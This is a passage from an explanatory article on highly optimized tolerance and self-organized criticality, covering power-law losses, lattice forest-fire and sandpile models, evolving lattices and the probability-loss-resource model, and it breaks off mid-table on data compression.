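# Robust-yet-fragile systems and the theory of highly optimized tolerance

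## Power laws, critical states and the phrase "robust yet fragile"

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory of why systems tuned to withstand common disturbances can suffer rare, very large failures. Jean Carlson, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology, introduced it in 1998 and 1999. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* gives the electric power grid as one example. The grid's many connections and protective relays keep it running through most disturbances, but a small and apparently harmless fault can set off a cascade that costs billions of dollars.

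Highly optimized tolerance competes with an older theory, self-organized criticality (SOC), which attributes large events to a state that some systems reach through their own dynamics, without any design. Both theories are meant to explain the same statistical pattern, the power law, and both use toy models of sandpiles and forests.

### Robustness is always robustness to something

A system can be "robust yet fragile" because it can be robust to some disturbances and fragile to others. A bridge, for example, may stay standing in any wind up to a given speed but collapse from corrosion. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) call a property of a system robust if it is invariant (stays the same) under a stated set of perturbations, or disturbances. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to specify the system,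 the property, the perturbations and a measure of how much change still counts as invariance. Fragility is the lack of invariance and needs the same details.

Alderson and Doyle describe reliability as robustness to component failure, efficiency as robustness to scarce resources, and scalability as robustness to changes in a system's size. These goals can conflict, since a system that runs on minimal resources may have no spare parts.

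The Ariane 5 rocket is one of their illustrations. It carried a backup flight control computer in case the primary one failed. On the first flight, a software fault crashed the primary computer shortly after launch, and the system switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The fault was in code left over from Ariane 4 that the rocket did not need in that phase of flight. Redundancy protected the rocket against a hardware fault in one computer, but not against a fault in software that both computers ran.

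Alderson and Doyle also make the much stronger claim that automated control systems are the main source of such combinations in complex systems, because the machinery that keeps things steady in normal conditions can do extreme damage when it fails or is hijacked. This claim does not follow from the definition alone, which allows a system to be robust in one respect and fragile in another but does not explain why gaining the robustness should make the system more fragile elsewhere. HOT is an attempt to explain this tradeoff.

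### Heavy tails and power laws

A quantity has a heavy tail if extremely large values are more likely than under an exponential distribution (Marković and Gros, 2013, *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*). The simplest heavy tail is a power law, in which the chance of an event of size $s$ or more is proportional to $s^{-\alpha}$. A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

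Very large events are much more common under a power law than under a distribution with an exponential tail. In each of two hypothetical forests, one fire in ten burns at least 10 hectares. If fire sizes in the first forest have an exponential tail, every additional 10 hectares makes a fire ten times rarer. If fire sizes in the second follow a power law with an exponent of 1, a fire has to be ten times as large to be ten times rarer.

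| Fire of at least | Exponential tail | Power law, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hectares | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 hectares | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 50 hectares | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 100 hectares | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 hectares | 1 in $10^{100}$ | 1 in 1,000 |

In the exponential forest, the largest of a thousand fires can be expected to burn roughly 30 hectares, and the largest of ten thousand only about 40. In the power-law forest, the figures are roughly 1,000 and 10,000 hectares, so long experience there is a poor guide to how large a fire can get. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average fire size is infinite unless something, such as the edge of the forest, limits the largest fire.

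Researchers usually look for power laws on a cumulative log-log plot. They put event size on the horizontal axis and the share of events at least that large on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A power law appears as a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, while an exponential tail bends downward more and more steeply. Many papers instead plot the frequency of events of each exact size. A power law is straight on that plot too, but the slope is steeper by one, so an exponent of 2.5 there corresponds to 1.5 on the cumulative plot.

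A straight-looking line on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law. Marković and Gros show that other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, can pass for a power law over a limited range of sizes. They also describe how Clauset and colleagues reanalyzed data sets that earlier researchers had classed as power laws by fitting lines. Some of these turned out to follow exponential or log-normal distributions. For others, both a power law and the alternatives remained viable.

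### Percolation and the critical density

Physicists already knew of one setting, percolation, in which power laws arise reliably. Percolation theory studies lattices filled at random. In a forest model, for example, each site on a large square grid has a tree with probability $p$, independently of the others. Trees on adjacent sites belong to the same cluster, and a spark that lands on a tree burns its whole cluster.

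At low densities the clusters are small and so are the fires. As $p$ rises the clusters merge, and at a critical density, about 0.592 for sites on a square lattice, a connected cluster first spans the grid. Above that density a single giant cluster takes up a fixed share of the lattice, regardless of the lattice's size. If it covers 60% of the sites, a random spark has a 60% chance of hitting it and then burns 60% of the lattice. The average loss from the giant cluster alone is therefore 36% of the lattice.

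The power law appears at the boundary between these regimes. At the critical density of 0.592, clusters come in all sizes and have ragged, fractal outlines. They have a typical size only when the density is higher or lower.

Percolation was an awkward explanation for power laws in nature because the density has to be set to the critical value, and it is hard to see what would do that for earthquakes or forests. Self-organized criticality was an answer to this difficulty.

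### The sandpile

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, proposed that some systems move to a critical point by themselves. Their best-known model is a sandpile on a square grid. Every site holds a whole number $z$, which one can read as the local slope of the pile, and all sites share a threshold $K$. The rules are:

- If $z$ exceeds $K$ at some site, that site topples. Its own $z$ drops by 4, and $z$ at each of its four neighbours rises by 1.
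- All sites above the threshold topple together, and the process repeats until no site is above it.
- On the boundary $z$ is always 0, so whatever reaches the edge disappears.

Suppose $K$ is 3. A site that stands at 3 and receives one more unit topples to 0 and passes a unit to each neighbour. Any neighbour that also stood at 3 then topples too. Adding one unit can therefore start a toppling that stops at once or spreads across the grid, depending on how many nearby sites already stood at 3.

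In the 1987 simulations the pile started far too steep and collapsed until it was stable. The three physicists then nudged single sites and counted how many others each nudge affected. On a grid of 50 by 50 sites, the frequencies of avalanche sizes fell on a straight line over about two decades, with a slope of 0.98. That slope is for avalanches of exactly a given size. The cumulative exponent is one less, or roughly zero, so the cumulative curve falls very slowly until the size of the grid cuts it off. Marković and Gros reproduce later, larger simulations in which the slope is about 1.15 for small avalanches and 1.31 for large ones, so even this model does not follow a single power law.

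A common later version adds grains one at a time at random sites, each after the previous avalanche has finished. Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1996), in *Forest fires and other examples of self-organized criticality*, explain why this version becomes critical. Toppling moves grains without destroying any, and grains leave only at the edge. In the long run, one grain must leave for each that arrives, which can happen only if some avalanches extend over distances comparable to the size of the pile. A pile that is too flat steepens as grains accumulate, while one that is too steep loses more grains than it receives. "Self-organized" means that this balance sets the slope without outside tuning.

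The result depends on grains being conserved. Clar and colleagues note that breaking this rule locally usually destroys the critical state. They add that real sandpiles behave differently, mainly because inertia keeps a large avalanche sliding after the slope has become gentle.

### The forest-fire model

Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl published a model in 1992 in which nothing is conserved. Each site of a lattice is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. In every time step:

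- a burning tree becomes an empty site;
- a tree catches fire if at least one nearest neighbour is burning;
- a tree with no burning neighbour catches fire with a small probability $f$, which stands for lightning;
- an empty site grows a tree with probability $p$.

The model needs three well-separated time scales. A fire has to burn out long before new trees grow at its edge, and trees have to grow much faster than lightning strikes them.

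A short calculation in Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1994), in *Scaling laws and simulation results for the self-organized critical forest-fire model*, gives the average size of a fire. Let $\rho$ be the share of sites with trees and $N$ the number of sites. In each step lightning ignites about $f\rho N$ trees, and about $p(1-\rho)N$ new trees grow. Once the forest has settled into a steady state, as many trees burn as grow, so the average number lost per strike is

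$$\bar{s} \approx \frac{p}{f}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

Simulations of the two-dimensional model settled at a tree density of about 0.41. At that density, if the growth rate is a thousand times the lightning rate, the average fire burns about 1,440 trees. Halving the lightning rate barely changes the density, so the average fire roughly doubles in size. There are half as many fires, and the forest loses about as many trees per year as before.

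The model is "self-organized" in a weaker sense than the sandpile. Growth and fire together set the density, and nobody has to choose special values for $p$ and $f$, but the model approaches a critical state only as $f/p$ approaches zero. Clar and colleagues defend this as a mild requirement because processes on very different time scales are common in nature, while it is uncommon for a parameter to happen to have one exact value.

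The model certainly produces fires over an enormous range of sizes, but researchers disagree about whether it is critical. Its density of 0.41 is well below the percolation threshold of 0.592, and the forest is a patchwork in which most patches are either far too sparse or far too dense to be critical. In 2002 Grassberger, in *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, ran it on lattices of up to 65,536 by 65,536 sites with lightning as rare as one strike per 256,000 attempts to grow a tree. The scaling laws that earlier groups had reported did not hold at these sizes, and the density kept rising slowly. Grassberger conjectured that it eventually reaches 0.592, but estimated that a test would take many orders of magnitude more computing. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) supports those who doubt that the model is critical, and *Some Properties of Sandpile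 Models as Prototype of Self-Organized Critical Systems* (2020) still describes the question as under discussion.

### Highly optimized tolerance and three separate claims

HOT attributes heavy tails to optimization. Carlson and Doyle start from the same lattice of trees but let a designer, or natural selection, arrange it to keep as many trees as possible, given where sparks usually land. They list four features of the resulting systems: high performance that is robust to the uncertainties the design allowed for, hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances, specialized and structured configurations, and power laws. A critical state shares only the power laws, which Carlson and Doyle call the "least consequential" of the four. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) generalizes this account, arguing that structured internal configurations and "robust yet fragile" behaviour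 are the most important features of complexity and inevitably go together.

Discussions of these ideas often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The heavy-tail claim: losses are heavy-tailed.
- The sensitivity claim: a tuned design is sensitive to what its designers did not tune it for.
- The suppression claim: suppressing small events makes later ones larger.

Both theories imply heavy tails, so a straight line on a plot of real fires cannot show which theory is right. HOT implies heavy tails for a broad class of risks, but not all. If sparks fall evenly over the lattice, the best layout divides it into equal cells and all fires are about the same size.

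Sensitivity to small design flaws is a feature of HOT systems rather than critical ones. A tree that grows in a firebreak lets a fire through, whereas moving a few trees in a random forest leaves the distribution of fires unchanged. Bak and colleagues presented insensitivity to parameters as a main attraction of their theory of self-organized criticality. A system can also be sensitive to design flaws when its losses have no heavy tail.

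HOT does not imply the suppression claim, at least in its basic form, because the designer fixes the forest's layout before a spark lands and nothing grows back afterward. The Drossel-Schwabl model does imply a version of it, because its formula for average fire size gives larger fires when there are fewer ignitions. That formula assumes only that burning balances regrowth, so doubts about whether the model is critical do not affect it. However, it describes a reduction in ignitions of every kind, which differs from putting out small fires while large ones escape.

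AI developers now harden their systems by training models against known failures, or adding safeguards, to make those failures rarer. Do the hardened systems then show the same pattern, with fewer everyday failures but a special sensitivity to whatever the hardening left out, and larger rare failures?

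## Lattice simulations of an optimized forest

Carlson and Doyle simulated a forest arranged to lose as little as possible to fire. The 1998 version used a square lattice of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds one tree. As in the percolation model, a spark that hits a tree burns that tree's whole cluster.

They scored each layout by its yield, the average share of the lattice still covered by trees after the spark. If $\rho$ is the density of trees before the spark and $\langle f\rangle$ is the expected share of the lattice that burns, the yield is

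$$Y = \rho - \langle f\rangle.$$

An empty lattice has a yield of zero, and so does a full one, because any spark burns all of it. The density of the best layouts is between these extremes and depends on how much control the designer has over the position of each tree.

When trees are placed at random, percolation theory gives the yield. On a very large lattice, fires are negligible below the critical density of about 0.59, so the yield equals the density $\rho$. Above it, the giant cluster covers a share $P_\infty$ of the lattice and the average fire burns a share $P_\infty^2$, so the yield is $\rho - P_\infty^2$. At a density of 0.9, nearly every tree belongs to the giant cluster, the average fire burns about 81% of the lattice, and the yield is only 0.09. The yield therefore peaks at about 0.59, at the critical density. On a 32 by 32 lattice, the transition is more gradual and the peak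 somewhat lower.

### Where the sparks land

The position of the sparks makes no difference to a random forest, since on average all its regions are alike. A designer, however, can put protection where it is most useful. Carlson and Doyle gave the site in row $i$ and column $j$ a spark probability $P(i)P(j)$, where

$$P(x) \propto 2^{-\left[(m_x + x/N)/\sigma_x\right]^2}.$$

Here $N$ is 32. In one direction $m$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, and in the other $m$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. Each factor is a piece of the tail of a normal distribution, so sparks become rarer very quickly with distance from the upper left corner. About 93% of sparks land in the 8 by 8 block at that corner, a sixteenth of the lattice. A site in the opposite corner is roughly $10^{20}$ times less likely to receive a spark than one in the upper left.

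Carlson and Doyle chose such a thin-tailed distribution because a power law in the sparks would have made a power law in the fire sizes unsurprising.

### Two ways to optimize the layout

The simpler method starts from a full lattice and clears horizontal and vertical lines of sites as firebreaks. The lines divide the forest into rectangular cells, and a fire cannot leave the cell where it starts. The designer chooses only the number and positions of the lines, so a computer can search for the best grid directly.

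The best grid has many firebreaks near the upper left corner and few elsewhere. A firebreak replaces some trees, but it saves others in proportion to both the size of the cell it divides and the chance of a spark there. Suppose a cell of 10 by 10 trees receives half of all sparks, so it contributes 50 trees to the expected loss. A firebreak through the middle would replace 10 trees and save about 25. A cell of 20 by 20 trees that receives 1% of sparks contributes only 4 trees to the expected loss. Dividing it would replace 20 trees and save about 2, so the designer leaves it whole.

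Large fires remain possible in the best layout because the firebreaks needed to prevent them would remove more trees than they save on average. The layout keeps common fires small but allows rare ones to grow large, which produces a heavy tail in the distribution of fire sizes.

The other method is closer to natural selection. It starts with an empty lattice and plants one tree at a time, always on the site that gives the highest expected yield at that step. Nobody tells the algorithm to build firebreaks, but they appear because some sites are expensive to fill. Suppose an empty site separates two clusters of $a$ and $b$ trees, which receive sparks with probabilities $P_a$ and $P_b$. A tree there would join them, and the expected loss would rise by about

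$$P_a(b+1) + P_b(a+1)$$

trees, plus a small term for sparks that hit the new tree itself. If both clusters have 50 trees and each receives 5% of sparks, planting one tree adds about 5 trees to the expected loss. The algorithm leaves that gap open for as long as it has better options. If each cluster receives only 0.1% of sparks, the added loss is about a tenth of a tree, and filling the gap is worthwhile. Yield peaks when every remaining gap would cost more than the one tree it could hold. After that, each further tree lowers the yield.

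The algorithm examines very few of the possible layouts. At a density of 0.9, it has about 100 empty sites to choose from at each step, while there are more than $10^{140}$ ways to arrange that many empty sites on the lattice. It could easily miss the best layout, but it still finds very good ones.

### Yields and fire sizes

The one-tree-at-a-time method reached yields above 0.9 on the 32 by 32 lattice, compared with at most about 0.59 for any random forest. The forest's density rose through the critical value without any visible change in behaviour. The resulting layouts have compact patches of trees with clear barriers around them, unlike the ragged clusters of a critical forest.

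Fire sizes in both kinds of optimized forest had power-law tails. Carlson and Doyle found the same for several other spark distributions, including exponential ones. The tails also appeared at a range of densities below the peak yield, whereas a random forest has a power law only at the critical density. In one layout well below the peak, the algorithm had planted the dangerous corner with isolated trees in a checkerboard pattern. Carlson and Doyle (1999) extended the comparison to sandpiles, where adding design again produced power laws away from the critical state.

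A simulation on a 1,024-site lattice is weak evidence for a power law by itself. No fire can burn more than 1,024 trees, and one layout has a limited number of patches, so the curve covers at most three orders of magnitude in fire size. Carlson and Doyle report that they checked larger lattices numerically and derived the tail mathematically for some cases. Those derivations are stronger evidence than the straightness of the small-lattice plots.

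Average losses are easier to compare. Density cannot exceed 1, so a yield above 0.9 means that the average fire burns less than a tenth of the lattice, or fewer than about 100 trees. A random forest with a density of 0.9 would lose more than 800. Carlson and Doyle state more generally that expected fires are much smaller in an optimized forest than in a random one of the same density. The random forest near the critical density had the largest average fire of all the layouts they compared, even though it had the fewest trees.

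In the model, protection greatly lowers average harm when the designer knows the risks, so the model is not evidence that protection raises it. Adding a firebreak to an existing layout also cannot enlarge any fire, wherever the sparks land, because removing trees can only shrink the cluster that a given spark burns. The rare large fires occur in places the designer left unprotected, and they would have been at least as large without any firebreaks.

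### A flaw in a firebreak and a change in the sparks

The optimized forest has two weaknesses that a random one does not share. One is sensitivity to small construction errors, such as a tree in a firebreak. Carlson and Doyle do not quantify the damage, but the formula for joining two clusters can be used to work out an example. Suppose a patch of 10 trees receives 20% of sparks and a neighboring patch of 300 trees receives 0.5%. With the barrier between them intact, they contribute 3.5 trees to the expected loss. With one extra tree in the barrier, they become a single patch of 311 trees that receives more than 20% of sparks, and their contribution rises to about 64 trees. The frequent sparks in the small patch now burn the large one too, which the designer left undivided only because sparks there were rare.

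A few extra trees do little harm in a random forest because most of its empty sites are not blocking the spread of fire. In a dense optimized forest, almost every empty site is part of a barrier, so a tree growing on one can let fire cross.

The optimized forest is also vulnerable to a change in where sparks fall. Carlson and Doyle took a layout optimized for a Gaussian (normal) distribution of sparks and exposed it to sparks that fell evenly over the lattice. The frequency of fires then increased in proportion to their size, so large fires became the most common. When every site is equally likely to receive a spark, a patch's chance of burning is its share of the area, and the layout had large patches where few sparks were expected.

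A hypothetical forest of 1,000 trees illustrates the size of the effect. Its designer has enough firebreaks to make 13 patches and expects 97% of sparks to fall in one busy area of 100 trees. The tuned layout divides the busy area into ten patches of 10 trees and the other 900 trees into three patches of 300, each expected to receive 1% of sparks. The alternative layout has 13 equal patches. The table gives the average number of trees that burn, ignoring the sites the firebreaks occupy.

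| Layout | Sparks fall as expected | Sparks fall evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 13 patches, tuned to the expected sparks | 19 | 271 |
| 13 equal patches | 77 | 77 |
| No firebreaks | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The tuned layout is four times better than equal patches, a more cautious use of the same resources, if the designer is right about where sparks fall. If sparks fall evenly instead, the tuned layout is more than three times worse, and the share of sparks that start fires of 300 trees rises from 3% to 90%. Even then, the tuned forest loses far less than one without firebreaks.

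Some of this sensitivity is avoidable. Carlson and Doyle note that a designer can also protect against flaws or multiple sparks, with some loss of yield. Engineers commonly stay below the peak and accept a lower density, as in the layout with the checkerboard corner.

### How much design it takes

Carlson and Doyle (2000) studied lattices with increasing levels of design and found that even small amounts of design lead to HOT states. Despite the theory's name, the fragility does not depend on extreme optimization.

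Manning, Carlson and Doyle (2005), in *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes*, describe a random forest at the critical density as a design with one optimized parameter, the density. On this view, the critical forest is the simplest member of the HOT family. Each additional parameter the designer can adjust allows a finer spatial pattern and a higher yield.

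Setting two densities instead of one already makes a large difference. Suppose that 99% of sparks fall on the left half of a very large lattice, and that the designer can choose a density for each half but still plants trees at random. The best choice is to keep the left half just below the critical density, where fires stay small, and to fill the right half completely. The overall density is then about 0.795. The right half burns in 1% of cases, an average loss of 0.005, so the yield is about 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the best single density. But if sparks fall evenly across the lattice, the right half burns half the time and the yield drops to about 0.55, below that of the single-density forest.

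Some of the gain in yield, however, does not depend on predicting where sparks will fall. On the 32 by 32 lattice, two firebreaks in each direction produce nine patches of 10 by 10 trees. The density is 0.88 and the worst possible fire burns less than 10% of the lattice, so the yield is at least 0.78 wherever the sparks fall. Much of the improvement over a random forest therefore comes from having orderly barriers. Fitting the barriers to the expected sparks adds only the last step, from about 0.78 to above 0.9, and makes the forest vulnerable to a change in where sparks fall. A tree in a firebreak can let fire spread between patches in either layout, but in the equal grid those patches have only 100 trees each.

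### Lattices that evolve

In these models the designer knows the true spark distribution, whereas natural selection acts only on what organisms have experienced. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) examined this difference in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* by letting a population of lattices compete.

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,000 random lattices of 16 by 16 sites. Sparks were again concentrated in the upper left corner, and a site in the lower right corner was about 77,000 times less likely to receive one. In each generation every lattice had two offspring, and on average one site on one of the two changed from tree to empty or the reverse. They then removed every lattice with a yield below 0.4, followed by the least fit until at most 1,000 remained.

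The population contained two types of lattice, which Zhou and colleagues called hares and tortoises. They differed only in how the model calculated their fitness. A hare's fitness was its yield after one spark, which struck the same site on every hare in that generation. A tortoise's fitness was its average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by their probability. The 50 fittest lattices of each type had protected places in the population, and the rest competed for the other 900 places.

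Both types evolved dense patches with barriers near the upper left corner. The tortoises also kept a diagonal barrier closer to the lower right, where sparks were rare. The hares lost theirs because no spark fell in that area in most generations, so a hare that had replaced its barrier with trees had a slightly higher yield than one that had kept it.

As long as no rare spark landed, the hares did better and took nearly all the places, leaving the tortoises with their protected 50. Eventually a spark landed in the lower right. It burned so much of each hare that yields fell below 0.4, and the hares dropped back to their own protected 50. The tortoises survived and doubled in number every generation until the population was full again. The hares then outcompeted them, and the cycle repeated.

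The protected places keep this cycle going. Without them, one type took over within about ten generations, before either had evolved much, so the winner was a matter of luck. Tortoises lasted indefinitely if they won, while winning hares quickly evolved to high densities and then all died in a single rare event.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the sizes of losses, using 64 by 64 lattices over 20,000 generations. The tortoises' losses had a power-law tail. The hares' tail was heavier, with more large losses than an extrapolation from their small ones would predict. A forest at the critical density had a much flatter distribution than either type, but it ended at smaller sizes. Optimization allowed larger worst cases than a critical forest has, but it also gave the forest many more trees and a lower chance of a large loss.

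The sparks that killed the hares came from the same distribution as all the others, so the environment had not changed. The tortoises, whose fitness took that whole distribution into account, survived them. In this model, the extinctions come from selecting on too short a record of sparks, rather than from optimization itself. A rare spark was destructive because it was rare enough for the hares to have lost their protection against it. The same spark in the upper left corner would have burned one small patch.

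The pattern held when Zhou and colleagues changed some details. A lower survival threshold made the hares' collapses less frequent. When slowly mutating hares replaced the tortoises, the results were similar, although these hares took longer to develop barriers. In a further version, which they describe only briefly, lattices could migrate between a habitat with uneven sparks and one with even sparks. Lattices in the even habitat became generalists, with a roughly regular grid of barriers, and almost never suffered large extinctions. Those in the uneven habitat became specialists and eventually died out. Generalists then migrated in to replace them and became specialists themselves.

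Zhou and colleagues see parallels in the fossil record, where specialized species tend to be more vulnerable to extinction. They suggest that meteor impacts became so destructive partly because they had become rare, which allowed vulnerable specialists to evolve. The simulation shows that this idea is coherent, but it has only two types of organism and no food chains, so it offers little evidence about actual extinctions.

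### How far the toy models reach

Carlson and Doyle wrote that their lattice was "emphatically not" a realistic model of any specific system and had at best a remote connection with forest management. Its main use is to demonstrate that optimizing against a known, uneven risk is enough to produce both power-law tails and sensitivity to flaws, without a critical state. It does not show that real power grids or organisms developed heavy tails this way, or how close they are to an optimum.

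Carlson and Doyle proposed that a system is probably HOT if its behaviour changes radically when its parts are slightly rearranged or when specialized parts are replaced with more random ones. Their example is water in a pipe. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number (a measure of how strongly a flow tends toward turbulence) of about 100,000, while in rough, twisting pipes it becomes turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water for the same drop in pressure, but slight wall roughness or vibration can disrupt its flow.

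Manning and colleagues explain that the lattice model also has a flaw that becomes serious at large sizes. A firebreak across an $N$ by $N$ lattice uses $N$ of its $N^2$ sites, or $1/N$ of the total. On the 32 by 32 lattice that is about 3%, enough to force difficult choices. On a lattice a million sites wide, firebreaks spaced 1,000 sites apart in both directions would use only about 0.2% of the land, and no fire could burn more than a millionth of the forest. The yield would be almost perfect for any distribution of sparks. The designer would have no reason to tune the layout, and both the large fires and the fragility to a changed spark distribution would disappear.

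Taken literally, the model implies that good management could eliminate nearly all large forest fires at almost no cost. Carlson and Doyle had presented the near-perfect yield of very large lattices as a strength of design, but Manning and colleagues treat it as a defect because the model counts only the missing trees as the cost of a firebreak and omits the considerable expense of cutting and maintaining it. The theory's central tradeoff exists only while protection is scarce, so they turned to models that limit protective resources or put an explicit price on them.

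## Analytical models of limited protective resources

In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, Doyle and Carlson (2000) replaced the lattice with a list of possible events and a fixed amount of protective resources for the designer to divide among the events. They called this the probability-loss-resource (PLR) model. It is the simplest HOT model and can be solved in a few lines of algebra.

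### The ingredients of the PLR model

The model has $N$ kinds of event. Kind $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and causes a loss $l_i$, such as the area a fire burns. The designer gives it an amount $r_i$ of protection and tries to minimize the expected loss

$$J = \sum_i p_i l_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i r_i \le R,$$

where $R$ is the total budget. More protection means a smaller loss, according to

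$$l_i = \frac{c}{b}\left(r_i^{-b} - 1\right), \qquad b > 0.$$

The amounts $r_i$ range from 0 to 1, and an event with full protection causes no loss. The constant $c$ only sets the scale of the losses, while $b$ determines how fast they grow as protection decreases. When protection is scarce, halving it roughly doubles the loss if $b$ is 1 and quadruples it if $b$ is 2.

Geometry sometimes determines the value of $b$. An editor who splits a long document into linked files can halve the length of each file by doubling the number of cuts, so $b$ is 1. In a forest, doubling the total length of firebreaks halves the width of each cell and quarters its area, so $b$ is 2. In both cases $b$ equals the dimension $d$ of what the barriers divide.

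Other kinds of protection need not follow this rule. Manning and colleagues mention sprinklers, diffuse "sponges" that absorb a spreading failure, and feedback devices such as airbags, which deploy only in a crash. They say one has to work out the relation between protection and loss for each physical system.

The model also assumes that events are independent and that protection does not affect how often they occur. Doyle and Carlson point out that the second assumption is doubtful even for their own website example, because how an editor splits a document may change which parts people open.

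### Dividing the budget

At the best division, the last bit of protection saves the same expected loss wherever the designer puts it. Otherwise the designer could gain by moving some protection to where it saves more. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this condition into an equation. One adds the term $\lambda(\sum_i r_i - R)$ to $J$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $r_i$ to zero:

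$$-c\,p_i\,r_i^{-(1+b)} + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_i = \left(\frac{c\,p_i}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+b)}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ has the same value for every kind of event. Choosing it so that the amounts add up to $R$ gives

$$r_i = R\,\frac{p_i^{1/(1+b)}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/(1+b)}},$$

provided that no $r_i$ comes out above 1. Common events get more protection than rare ones, but less than in proportion to their probability. With $b = 1$, an event that is 100 times as likely gets 10 times as much. *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) treats this rule as one case of a more general "equipartitioning principle" for optimal designs.

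In an example with three kinds of event and with $b$, $c$ and $R$ all equal to 1, the loss is $1/r - 1$ and protection is proportional to the square root of probability. If the probabilities are 64/81, 16/81 and 1/81, their square roots are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1, so the three kinds of event receive 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13 of the resource.

| Event | Probability | Protection | Loss when it occurs | Share of expected loss |
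|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 64/81 (79%) | 8/13 | 0.625 | 0.49 |
| Occasional | 16/81 (20%) | 4/13 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| Rare | 1/81 (1.2%) | 1/13 | 12 | 0.15 |

The expected loss is about 1.09. A designer who gave each event a third of the budget would lose 2 every time. Tuning cuts the average loss by almost half but makes the worst loss six times as large.

Unlike the lattice, the PLR model supports a limited version of the suppression claim, because under a fixed budget, extra protection for common events must be taken from other events. Moving from the equal division to the tuned one reduces the common loss from 2 to 0.625 and raises the rare one from 2 to 12. The rare loss rises because the rare event loses protection; suppressing common events does not by itself increase it. With a budget of 2 instead of 1, the best division eliminates the common loss and also lowers the other two,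 to 0.25 and 4, compared with the tuned division of the smaller budget.

### Errors in the probabilities

The tuned division depends on the designer's estimates of the three probabilities. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the common event to the rare one adds about 0.11 to the average loss, because a loss of 12 replaces a loss of 0.625. A shift of about 8 points, which raises the rare event's probability from 1% to about 9%, brings the average loss to 2 and cancels the advantage over the equal division. If the designer had the three probabilities in reverse order, the average loss would be 9.9, about five times that of the equal division.

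The average loss cannot exceed the largest loss, which is 12 here. Doyle and Carlson argue more generally that errors in the probabilities can lead to losses about as large as that from the largest event. A more finely tuned design performs better, but its performance may also worsen more if the probabilities are wrong. They expect the most damaging errors to be in the probabilities of rare events, since these events get little protection.

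Some of the extra loss is unavoidable, however, because the risks themselves have increased. After the shift of 8 points, even a designer who knew the new probabilities would lose 1.53 on average. For small errors, most of the increase is unavoidable. A shift of one point adds 0.114 to the loss of the original design and would add 0.096 even if the design were perfectly re-tuned. The tuned design therefore performs well below its prediction after a modest change in risks, but it is much worse than the best available alternative only after a large change.

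### From the allocation rule to a power law

To see where the heavy tail comes from, one can run the solution backwards and ask how probable an event of a given size must have been. Protection is proportional to $p^{1/(1+b)}$, and $r^{-b}$ equals $1 + bl/c$, so

$$p_i \propto \left(1 + \frac{b\,l_i}{c}\right)^{-(1+1/b)}.$$

For losses much larger than $c/b$, the 1 is negligible and the relation becomes a power law, $p_i \propto l_i^{-(1+1/b)}$. The table above follows the full relation, since the loss plus 1 is eight times as large for the rare event as for the common one, and the rare event is $8^2 = 64$ times less likely.

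This formula gives the probability of each kind of event separately. If there are many kinds, with losses at closely and evenly spaced sizes, the exponent of the cumulative distribution is lower by one. The chance of losing at least $l$ then falls as $l^{-1/b}$, or $l^{-1/d}$ when the dimension sets $b$. The predicted exponent is 1 for documents and 1/2 for forests.

Doyle and Carlson tested the first of these on 130,000 web file transfers by 591 users at Boston University in 1994 and 1995. They fixed $b$ at 1, fitted $c$ and $R$ to the data, and got a close match. They also compared the $b = 2$ version to wildfire records.

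Doyle and Carlson say that nobody optimized the early web on purpose. They argue that the pooled data still closely match the theory as long as different sites depart from the optimum in roughly unrelated ways. This makes the theory easier to apply to real systems, but a good fit is then less informative about any one system.

Whether the exponent rises or falls with dimension may be more telling than its exact value. In PLR models, a lower dimension means a larger exponent and so fewer very large events, whereas in models of critical states, such as percolation and the standard sandpile, the exponent gets smaller. Doyle and Carlson illustrate the difference with the later web. If every file links to every other, the number of links grows as the square of the number of files, so $b$ falls to 1/2 and the predicted exponent rises to 2. They report that more recent web data had moved toward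 steeper power laws.

### Data compression as the exception

The PLR model generalizes a much older design problem. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied how to encode messages in as few characters as possible. The events are now the symbols of the message, and the loss $l_i$ is the length of the code word for symbol $i$. Short code words are a scarce resource because a receiver must be able to tell where one word ends and the next begins. If no code word may be the start of another, then binary code words have to satisfy Kraft's inequality,

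$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

A one-bit code word uses half of this budget, a two-bit word a quarter, and so on. If symbol $i$ uses a share $r_i = 2^{-l_i}$, its length is $l_i = -\log_2 r_i$. This logarithm is the limit of the PLR loss function as $b$ approaches zero. The allocation rule then gives each symbol a share equal to its probability, so the best length is $-\log_2 p_i$.

For four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the best code words are 0, 10, 110 and 111. They average 1.75 bits per symbol, while four code words of equal length would need 2.

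Solving the formula for $p_i$ gives $p_i = 2^{-l_i}$, so each additional bit of length corresponds to half the probability. This relation is exponential, not a power law. The table compares an event with one a million times rarer, when protection is scarce and the designer allocates it optimally.

| Problem | $b$ | Loss from the rarer event |
|---|---|---|
| Data compression | 0 | About 20 bits longer |
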